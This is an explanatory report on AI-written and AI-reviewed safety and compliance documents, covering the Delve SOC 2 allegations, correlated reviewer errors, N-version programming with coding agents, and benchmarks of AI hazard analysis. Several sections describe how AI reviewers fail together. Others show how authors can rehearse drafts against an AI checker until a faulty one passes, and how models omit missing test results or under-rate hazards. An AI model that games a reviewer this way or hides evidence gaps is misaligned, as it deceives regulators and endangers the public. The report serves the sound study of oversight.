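Delve's product probably used little AI. DeepDelver describes it as "practically devoid of any real AI" and says clients mostly clicked through pre-filled forms, including minutes for board meetings that never took place. Delve says these were only templates for clients to revise. Kaushik objects to the criticism of its AI and points to more than 600 automated tests.

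Both sides agree that Delve's AI could fill in security questionnaires, which large customers send to suppliers before buying. It answered about 70% of the questions for DeepDelver's company. But by that company's account, the AI drew its answers from policies that the company had adopted from Delve's templates without correcting them. Its answers to prospective buyers therefore included the false claim that the company had carried out a 200-hour penetration test, a simulated attack on its systems. Because the claim came from a policy and was not invented by the AI, a buyer who compared the questionnaire with the policy would have found that they matched.

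If the allegations are true, the main failure came from the parties' incentives. Delve wanted to deliver certificates quickly, its clients wanted to win contracts, and audit firms in its network had reason to keep the work coming. Ordinary templates were enough to make such a system circular. Repeated sentences and shared mistakes gave the drafts away, so a language model could make the same system harder to detect by wording each report differently.

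The clients also bore some responsibility. DeepDelver's company knew that its policies were inaccurate but kept quiet while using them to win customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies relying on flawed certificates may themselves be legally liable. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the American accountants' professional body has told the peer reviewers who inspect accounting firms to pay attention to the risks of high-volume SOC 2 work.

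### What the people who found the problems had

In each case, someone compared the document with something its author did not control. FDA investigators could see the factory itself. MHRA staff had the agency's own guidance, and Rudge knew what his colleague had actually written. DeepDelver had hundreds of other clients' reports, which no client would normally see because SOC 2 reports are confidential.

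Most of these comparisons were simple. A library catalogue search would have shown that the book Deloitte cited did not exist, and DeepDelver found the repeated sentences with a text search. This supports the case for automated review, since a program could have flagged the invented citations and the identical test results before anyone relied on them. It could also have detected that Purolea had no validation records, but no review of documents would have found the insects.

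But someone must also want to run the program. Delve held all of its clients' drafts, and an audit firm handled hundreds of them, so either could have searched them at any time. According to DeepDelver, both had a strong incentive not to. The pattern came out only when the files reached people who had become unhappy with the service.

Some buyers found a problem without any leak. DeepDelver says that many large customers never opened the SOC 2 report, but stricter ones asked to see the penetration test itself. The company could not produce it, and lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work. Asking for the evidence behind a claim takes little effort, and here it exposed the missing test even though the certificate looked fine.

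The checks also came at different stages. The MHRA caught the false references while it was still deciding whether to accept the response. By the time of the other checks, Purolea's drugs had gone on sale, Deloitte's report was public, and Delve's clients had been using their SOC 2 reports to win business.

### The failures nobody noticed

These cases came to light partly because the errors were crude. A reader can check whether a reference exists, and 259 identical test results look odd to anyone who sees them together. An outside reader is much less likely to notice when an AI-written safety analysis confuses a safe limit with a normal operating range, as Gordian's draft did. Such an analysis may be wrong about a reactor's safety margin even if every document it cites is real.

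Publicly known cases are therefore poor evidence of how common such failures are. A handful of scandals could mean that failures are rare, or that they are common and people seldom catch them. The Gujarat audits missed most of the plants that broke the limit, which is a reason not to assume that failures are rare. Estimating a rate for AI-written evidence would require checking a random sample of accepted documents against the equipment, tests and sources they describe. To show whether AI has made things worse, someone would have to do the same for documents written by people, because companies were sending regulators misleading paperwork long before they had language models.

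None of the four cases involves a documented accident, and no AI reviewer is known to have approved another model's work in any of them. They mostly involve conflicts of interest and inadequate information, problems already seen in the Nimrod and Gujarat cases. They offer almost no evidence on whether two AI systems would miss the same hazard.

A failure of that kind could also be hard to recognise after an accident. Investigators would find a hazard missing from both the supplier's analysis and the assessor's report, but they would find the same thing if two people had overlooked it. Unless both organisations had recorded which models they used and what prompts they gave them, nobody could tell whether a weakness shared by the models was the cause.

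## Why can a second AI check add so little?

The value of a second reviewer depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses it catches. A model that finds 90% of the faults in a safety case may still find very few of those that another model missed.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose two reviewers read the same hazard analysis and each misses 10% of its faults. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer misses 10% of the faults the first missed, so only 1% of the faults are missed by both.

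More faults get through if the reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Let p be the share that each reviewer misses and r the correlation between their misses, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss a fraction p of the faults, and their misses have a correlation of r, then both miss p² + r × p(1 − p) of the faults. The first term is the share both would miss if their misses were unrelated. The second is the covariance of their results, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each result has a variance of p(1 − p), and multiplying that by the correlation gives the covariance. With p at 10% and r at 0.5, both reviewers miss 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5% of the faults.

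| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Each reviewer scores 90% in every row, so nobody could tell the rows apart by testing the reviewers separately. The same problem arises with an author and a checker. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) splits the chance of accepting wrong work into the chance that the author is wrong and the chance that the checker accepts the work when it is wrong. Estimating the second chance requires testing the checker on mistakes this author makes, because a checker can do badly on these even if it does well on other authors' mistakes.

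### Some faults are hard for everyone

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never meet or share notes. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They worked at NASA on programs that separate teams write to the same specification, but their argument extends easily to reviewers.

For each fault, let θ be the share of all possible reviewers who would miss it, and let p be the average of θ over all faults. Two reviewers picked at random both miss a given fault with probability θ². The average of θ² over all faults is p² + Var(θ), which is the share of faults that both miss. This share equals p² only if every fault is equally hard to find, which is not realistic.

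Suppose 90% of the faults in a document are easy, and each reviewer misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each reviewer misses 82% of those. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%, as before. But the share that both miss is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%, almost seven times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is 0.64, and nearly all the faults that get past both are hard ones.

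Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little. With a third reviewer, 5.5% of faults still get past all three, and it takes twelve reviewers to get below the 1% that two independent reviewers would achieve. A reviewer who finds different faults hard helps far more. Suppose the second reviewer also misses 10% of faults overall, but the first reviewer finds all of the second's hard faults easy. Only 0.36% of faults then get past both, fewer than with two independent reviewers.

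Anyone with a checklist can easily spot a missing test report in the brake controller's safety case, but a sensor failure that nobody wrote down is hard to find. An engineer who unplugs sensors on a test car may be poor at spotting missing reports and still be the best second check available, because this testing can reveal failures that the documents omit.

Some faults are hard for language models in particular to find. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) planted errors in worked solutions to mathematical problems and asked AI judges to assess them. When the error was a wrong number in an intermediate step, each judge accepted 86% to 100% of the solutions. A panel of these judges would have been little better at finding such errors than any one of them.

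### Independently written programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence used human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, a computer runs all of them, and a majority vote decides the output. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

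Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, where it ran on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

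Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

One of the shared mistakes was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. If the points are in line, the angle is zero when that point is at one end and 180 degrees when it is between the others. More than one programmer left out the 180-degree case. The specification was clear, and Knight and Leveson put the mistake down to a weak grasp of geometry.

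Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three former students rejected the result. They objected to what they called casual programming methods and to the short entry test, and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

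Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had never tested for independence. Programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument. A group led by Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, later tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also found that the failures were not independent.

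However, letting three programs vote in Knight and Leveson's experiment cut the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, and they did not conclude that redundancy was useless. They objected to engineers calculating a reliability figure by assuming that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify that assumption for software that must almost never fail.

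The reply also describes a study of eight programs in which Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that made programs fail together. If programmers tend to overlook a case, the people who design the tests probably overlook it too.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. More than half of those 48 never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

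Using a different agent system often did not change which inputs a program failed on. Ron and colleagues looked at 158 pairs of programs from different systems in which both programs had failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs had drawn a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

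Having three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests, although a vote cannot remove a mistake that two of the three share. Most of the reduction came from outvoting bad programs, and one very bad program accounted for over half of all the failures. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for groups of three.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on a wider range of problems (224). Combining five programs by vote gave 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 24% when all five came from the same model. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect on how similar the failures were. Failures were more similar on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size,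 and safety problems often lie in edge cases. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because there were about twice as many edge-case tests and the measure tends to rise with the number of tests.

### How alike are the errors of language models?

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. A checker that would have made the author's mistake will probably approve it. Some of the agreement between models is expected, though, because question writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers.

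In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, which here gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected.

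If two reviewers each missed 10% of faults and their errors had the same correlation, about 4.5% of faults would get past both. But Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may be ambiguous sentences that the models read differently from most people.

Other studies report how much two models' errors overlap, measured as the share of items missed by at least one model that both missed. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports this overlap for models that sorted texts into categories. In one dataset, the overlap between text-generating models averaged 52%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were unrelated.

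*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports much lower figures for newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked the work of AI agents against marking criteria, and their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. This is encouraging, but the overlap expected by chance depends on how often each model was wrong. Two models with unrelated errors would overlap by about 5% if each were wrong 10% of the time, and by about 18% if each were wrong 30% of the time.

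The highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. Much of this is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But the researchers also suggest two causes that are plausible for other tasks. The large models learn from much of the same public internet, and their developers adjust them with human feedback in similar ways.

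### Do better models err more alike?

Two studies from 2025 suggest that different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern among 130 models. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from other developers and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

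Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, and their models are now well out of date. Newer evidence is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways, although repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors stayed correlated when researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier model. It is still unknown whether the newest models err more alike when they review safety documents.

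Even if better models make more correlated errors, they may still be the safer choice. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same fault 3.7% of the time. If two better reviewers each miss 3%, with a correlation of 0.6, that figure is only 1.8%. The better pair lets through about half as many faults, even though its second reviewer catches only 39% of the faults the first one misses, compared with 63% in the weaker pair.

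### Does another vendor's model help?

Using another vendor's model for the second check usually helps somewhat, but less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions, so most of the agreement would remain after a switch of vendor. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models on programming tasks and found 104 names of non-existent software packages that all five had invented.

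In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) ran a more direct test on 30 pieces of code and text, all written by a Claude model, that contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another vendor's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The study is small, and its single author could not verify some of the session records.

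A second check may add more if it uses a different type of model. In two of the text-sorting tasks, the errors of text-generating models overlapped about 2.2 times as much with each other as with the errors of RoBERTa, an older type of model better suited to classifying text than to writing it. RoBERTa could not review a safety case, but the comparison supports the earlier arithmetic about reviewers who find different things hard.

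Changing vendor also leaves a subtler bias in place. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others and found that the nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

### Models reviewing their own work

Using the same model as author and reviewer should be the worst case, but the bias is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answer may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tests this on questions with objectively correct answers. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give them, they were more likely to favour them. Making the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias.

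Some of a model's apparent bias toward its own answers is just poor judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing models with equally capable substitutes, which removed almost all of the measured self-preference on one mathematics test. But 7 of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers on a broad multiple-choice test.

In the cleanest experiment, reported in *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged all the wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. This held after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges in general accepted each model's errors.

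*Hard2Verify* (2025) illustrates why those allowances matter. In its tests on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's answers. Gemini may therefore have missed its own mistakes because they were hard to detect, rather than because it has a blind spot for them.

Review by the same model can still be worthwhile. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons why a model may catch errors it made while writing. When reviewing, it can concentrate on one claim, compare several attempts at the same task, look up a source or redo a calculation. The last two help because they give the reviewer evidence that is not in the draft.

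### Reviewing only what the author wrote

An author's documents can all be consistent without being true, as in the broken sensor example. If a fault leaves no trace in the documents, every document reviewer will miss it, so θ for that fault is 1. If 5 in every 100 faults leave no trace, no number of document reviewers, human or AI, can get the miss rate below 5%.

The documents can also mislead the reviewer. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested ten models, most of them small, by putting wrong answers into their conversations. Accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the wrong answer came from the user and by 37% when it appeared to be the model's own earlier answer. An AI reviewer that reads the author's conclusion before forming its own view could be misled in a similar way, as could a human reviewing an AI draft.

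The evidence an AI reviewer can see may matter more than who built the reviewer. Suppose a supplier's summary of its brake tests overstates the safety margin. The supplier's own model could find the error if it had the raw measurements and recalculated the margin, but a rival vendor's model could not find it from a summary whose figures all agree with each other.

### Rehearsing against the reviewer

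Drug companies now have good reason to expect that the FDA will use AI to read their submissions. Turow, in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a note for the law firm Skadden, advises them to run submissions through AI before filing so they can address what such a tool is likely to flag. Turow says manufacturers are already building tools for this. Wagner, in *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*, recommends making filings "AI-ready" by using consistent terms and clear cross-references, and making sure every conclusion traces back to the data.

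This is mostly good advice. If an AI tool detects that a conclusion contradicts a table and the company corrects the conclusion, the filing improves. FDA reviewers also get a clearer document and can spend their time on harder questions. Companies have long held mock inspections for the same reason.

An AI check adds little if the author can keep rewording a draft without fixing the fault. Suppose a faulty draft has a 5% chance of getting past an AI reviewer. If the author tries 20 drafts and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the author may simply keep editing until a draft passes.

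The 64% is only an illustration, because it assumes independent tries and drafts of the same document are not independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between an automated checker's errors on eight answers to the same question, so the eight answers counted as only about 1.7 independent ones. If every draft got the same verdict, 20 tries would be no better than one, and the chance of passing would stay at 5%. But an author who rewrites the text to meet each objection could do better than 64%.

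Rehearsal also makes a pass weaker evidence that a filing is sound. Suppose that 20 out of 100 filings contain a serious fault, and that the regulator's AI passes all the sound filings and 5% of the faulty ones. Without rehearsal, 81 filings pass and one of them is faulty. If each filer with a faulty filing tries 20 independent drafts on the same AI and never fixes the fault, about 93 filings pass and 13 of them are faulty. The share of faulty filings among those that pass rises from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 7, even though the regulator's AI has not changed.

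So the effect of rehearsal depends on what companies do with the objections. If the tool finds no evidence that the brake controller can recognise a broken sensor, the supplier can run the test or write a more persuasive paragraph. The paragraph may sometimes be enough to pass the audit, as it was with the AI auditor in some of Strange Loop Canon's cases.

Rehearsal will also improve filings mainly in the respects that the tool can judge. Turow reports that Steven Musser, a senior FDA official, warned that AI does not weigh the quality of scientific evidence. It might report that a substance was found dangerous in 100 papers and not in three others, without assessing which studies were better. A company that rehearsed against such a tool could remove every inconsistency from its filing and never learn that its main study was weak. Companies could also try to manipulate an AI reviewer, which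 regulators should treat as a security problem.

If the company and the regulator use the same model on the same documents, the company already knows the likely result when it files. The regulator then learns almost nothing new from a pass.

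## How well does AI write and review safety documents?

Correlated errors would matter little if AI models made few errors when writing and reviewing safety documents. Researchers have tested this mostly on small examples and have rarely counted how many real faults a model finds.

### What researchers had shown by early 2025

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for the research behind the growing interest in AI for certification. They found 14 works on language models and assurance cases. Seven proposed that a model write all or part of the argument, and four that it translate parts of the argument into a formal language. Six proposed that a model suggest defeaters, which are doubts or counter-arguments that would undermine a claim in an assurance case. For example, if the claim is that a brake controller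 recognises a broken sensor, one defeater is that nobody tested the controller with a sensor that fails only now and then.

Only eight of the 14 works described a study of whether the idea worked, and Graydon and Lehman sort these studies into three kinds:

- Knowledge checks quizzed a model about the notation, for example on whether one element of a diagram can have several others beneath it. The answers are in manuals that anyone can find online, and someone who knows how to draw an assurance case may still have no idea whether a reactor is safe.
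- Replication checks tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written.
- Comparative studies looked for the best model or prompt, usually by the same comparison with human work. They can rank models, but even the best one may not be good enough.

*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could reproduce the defeaters (reasons a claim might not hold) that people had written for claims in two assurance cases. One case covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other covered a small drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters and completely missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested some sensible new ones, such as that birds might attack the drone and make it use extra power to dodge them.

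Graydon and Lehman give several reasons why replication proves little. The published examples were older than the models' training data, so a model might be repeating text it was trained on. The examples were also small and came from academic papers, which leave out much of what a real certification needs. Finally, matching the original is useful only if the original was good.

The drone battery case partly addresses the point about training data, because Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently written it and the model did about as well on it. But the case had just six claims. The misses are also worrying, because GPT-3.5 struggled with defeaters that questioned a hidden assumption. For the collider, it missed an analyst's question about whether the protection system was monitoring the right signal. The equivalent question for the brake controller would be whether a reading of zero means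 that the wheel has stopped.

Graydon and Lehman concluded that the studies had not demonstrated efficacy. They found no evidence that the models' abilities would extend to a full safety argument in any field, but they did not show the opposite, and the models they covered are now old. One of their points applies regardless of the model. If a model's strength is that it has absorbed common patterns of defeaters, it should be compared with an engineer using a checklist of those patterns, who may do just as well.

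### Hazard analyses that look right

Most studies of AI as an author concern hazard analysis, and most of those used models that are now out of date. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT might be too unreliable to analyse an automatic emergency brake without human help, but that it might outperform human experts if people designed the process carefully. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) still found weaknesses in stand-alone analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini.

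An AI-written hazard analysis can look much like an expert's even when most of its accident scenarios are invalid. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through a process plant's piping diagram and ask what would happen if, for instance, a flow stopped or reversed. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models doing this alone from the same diagram. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model. Their worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid.

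Gemini listed the most scenarios, at about 34 per worksheet. Even if 37% of those were valid, an engineer would have to pick out about 13 valid scenarios from 21 invalid ones. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, which work only if staff follow them, and suggested few other kinds of protection.

In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) tested a somewhat newer model, Claude Opus 4.1. The model invented two accidents in which a tube ruptures inside a reactor's steam generator, then analysed how the operators might fail to respond. Two experts in the analysis method, which the NRC developed, reviewed the result.

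The model showed extensive knowledge of nuclear plants and described realistic accidents. But its analysis skipped required steps, including the timeline, and used terms from other methods. It also drew conclusions about the dominant failures before doing the calculations that would identify them. Hildebrandt and Arigi noticed that two of its safety settings might not belong to the same plant design. The test was hard because the model had no plant-specific data or procedures and had to rely on its training. A model with that information and the method's manual might do much better.

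AI-written assurance cases can also contain plausible pieces that don't fit together. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared cases written by GPT-4o with human-written ones. The GPT-4o cases had counterparts for 75% to 99% of the elements in the human-written cases, but agreement on the links between elements, which show what supports what, was only 0.18 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

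Even the first figure may be generous, because the average similarity between the texts was only about 0.1 or less, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The comparison also had weaknesses that count in GPT-4o's favour. It used only seven human-written cases, and GPT-4o had to add the links in a separate step because the original data lacked them.

### How recent models rate hazards in cars

The best test of fairly recent models uses real records from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) collects 3,000 records from hazard analyses of car motors delivering unrequested drive force, and tests nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them.

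Under ISO 26262, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the driving situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. They then use a table in the standard to convert these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). A hazard below level A is labelled QM (quality management) and needs no special safety measures under the standard. A rating that is too low therefore makes the requirements for all later work less strict.

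GPT-5.5 chose the right level for 41.5% of the records. The most accurate model scored 53%, but a model can score well on accuracy by favouring common levels. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on macro-F1, which gives rare levels the same weight as common ones, but that score was only 0.26 out of 1. Human engineers who reviewed the records agreed on about 90% of the entries, although they were checking existing work, which probably made agreement easier.

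The most dangerous mistake is to label a real hazard QM. Across the nine models, this happened to 14.9% of the hazards that experts had rated A, B or C. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. An assessor could still easily find a rating more convincing when it comes with a page of reasoning.

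Wu and colleagues say that the models were better at describing hazards than at rating them. This claim holds mainly for naming the people at risk, where most scores were above 0.9 out of 1, but no model scored above 0.2 for explaining how the fault would lead to the dangerous event in the given situation. Another AI model gave these scores, but it agreed closely with certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs.

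The models saw only three worked examples each time, so a company that trained a model on its own records might get considerably better ratings. Until someone shows this, a supplier could reasonably use these models to suggest hazards but should not let them set the safety level.

### When evidence is missing

An AI author also has to deal with gaps in its sources. Suppose the brake supplier asks a model to summarise its test results, and the folder contains no result for the broken sensor, perhaps because nobody ran the test. The model could report the gap, invent a result, or summarise the other tests without mentioning the sensor.

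Failing to report a missing test is far more serious than writing a clumsy sentence. An assessor can see a clumsy sentence and ask what it means, but can't tell from the summary that the model left out a warning. The traceability matrix may then link the broken-sensor requirement to the summary, and the assurance case may cite both. Probably only someone who asked for the original test result would notice.

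A well-designed tool can make such gaps visible. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen model to write 70 assurance cases meant to show that a wildfire monitoring product meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. The model was instructed to be explicit about gaps, and 49 of its 356 items of evidence cited no document. The researchers treat these as useful warnings of missing documentation, which is fair as long as somebody follows them up.

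The other 307 items cited a source, so a reader could trace them, but Ikhwantri and colleagues say their measure does not cover whether the evidence is correct.

The tool's own procedures can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies hazard analysis to AI safety-analysis tools. The hazards it identifies include issuing a report with unresolved validation errors and failing to log a call to a model. Both have straightforward remedies, such as blocking the report until a person has dealt with the errors.

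### Tests of AI reviewers

A reviewer's main job is to find faults, but the published tests mostly measure other things.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published assurance cases. The cases used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which links claims, arguments and evidence in a tree diagram. The models read a text version and applied four criteria from the notation's standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is complete and clear, and whether any defeater undermines it. Three kinds of prompt, with five runs of each, produced 960 reviews in total.

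One of the researchers then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average of 1.95 when it had step-by-step instructions and a worked example. The reviews generally scored worst on usefulness. With the same instructions and example, GPT-4.1's average for usefulness ranged from 2.35 to 3.75 depending on the criterion.

These ratings measure the quality of the text. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they could not calculate what share of them the models found. A well-written review that missed the most serious hazard might still have received a high rating.

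The cases did contain some obvious faults. For example, the case for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers claims that the designers have dealt with the risk of an overdose, but gives no support for this. In one review, DeepSeek-R1 flagged the gap and sensibly requested test results. But all four models missed some unsupported claims, which are among the easiest faults to find. Gemini also reported that a properly supported claim lacked support, apparently because another claim had the same label.

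The four models barely agreed on how good each case was. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Reviewers who score almost at random also disagree, so this disagreement doesn't show that the models would make a good panel.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, automate the later step of judging whether an AI's suggested defeaters are any good. They used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. Two people had already rated how well each one explained the flaw, its location and why it mattered. Their agreement was poor to moderate (kappa between −0.02 and 0.44). The automatic grader combined simple classifiers with BERT, an older type of language model.

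Rohlinger and colleagues report an average score of 0.84 out of 1 for agreement with the human raters, which doesn't measure whether the defeaters exposed real faults. The score is also less impressive than it sounds because the test used mostly defeaters on which the two raters had disagreed, and it appears to count a match with either of them. The same kind of grader scored only 0.43 to 0.69 when compared with one human rater at a time. It also gave the top mark in 169 of 184 ratings, so it would filter out very little.

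In the most careful of these tests, *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had gpt-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, such as tools for credit scoring or traffic safety. Each excerpt addressed one article of the EU's AI Act, and the researchers steered the model towards describing a violation in about two thirds of them. Three people from a group of six with legal training then rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how likely the system was to comply.

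Ten models rated the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120, and its weighted kappa of 0.863 shows strong agreement. The experts agreed only moderately among themselves, and rated one credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5. A model that can match the median of three such experts could be a useful assistant.

Other models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher score than the experts' median for 54% of the excerpts and a lower one for under 2%. A safety reviewer with that tendency would pass many documents that an expert would question. Asking GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh reduced its bias but made it worse on every other measure.

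AIReg-Bench also measured agreement with experts, but AI wrote its documents, which limits what that agreement can show. A model asked to illustrate a particular breach may make it easier to spot than a real company would. Marino and colleagues worked to avoid this after simple prompts produced very obvious breaches, and the experts generally found the final excerpts plausible. But the systems described in the excerpts do not exist, so no reviewer could discover that a document was untrue.

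The same design could support a better test. The instructions specified how each faulty excerpt should break the law, so the researchers could count how many of the intended breaches each model found. They would first have to confirm that gpt-4.1-mini had written each breach into the text.

### People also write poor assurance cases

AI doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using, because people often do this work badly. The flawed Nimrod safety case had human authors and a human adviser. Yu and colleagues describe how reviewers faced with hundreds of pages may check the presentation instead of the argument. An AI reviewer that missed a third of the faults could still be better than a human assessor who read a tenth of the file.

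*People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025), a talk prepared with the computer scientist John Rushby, distinguishes two kinds of struggle. One is the labour of handling long, complicated documents, and automating it would lose little. The other is the struggle to explain why a system is safe, which is how people come to understand the system. An engineer who works out how a brake sensor might fail will need that knowledge when the design changes. A model could write an equally good document but leave the engineers knowing less, and none of the tests above would detect the loss.

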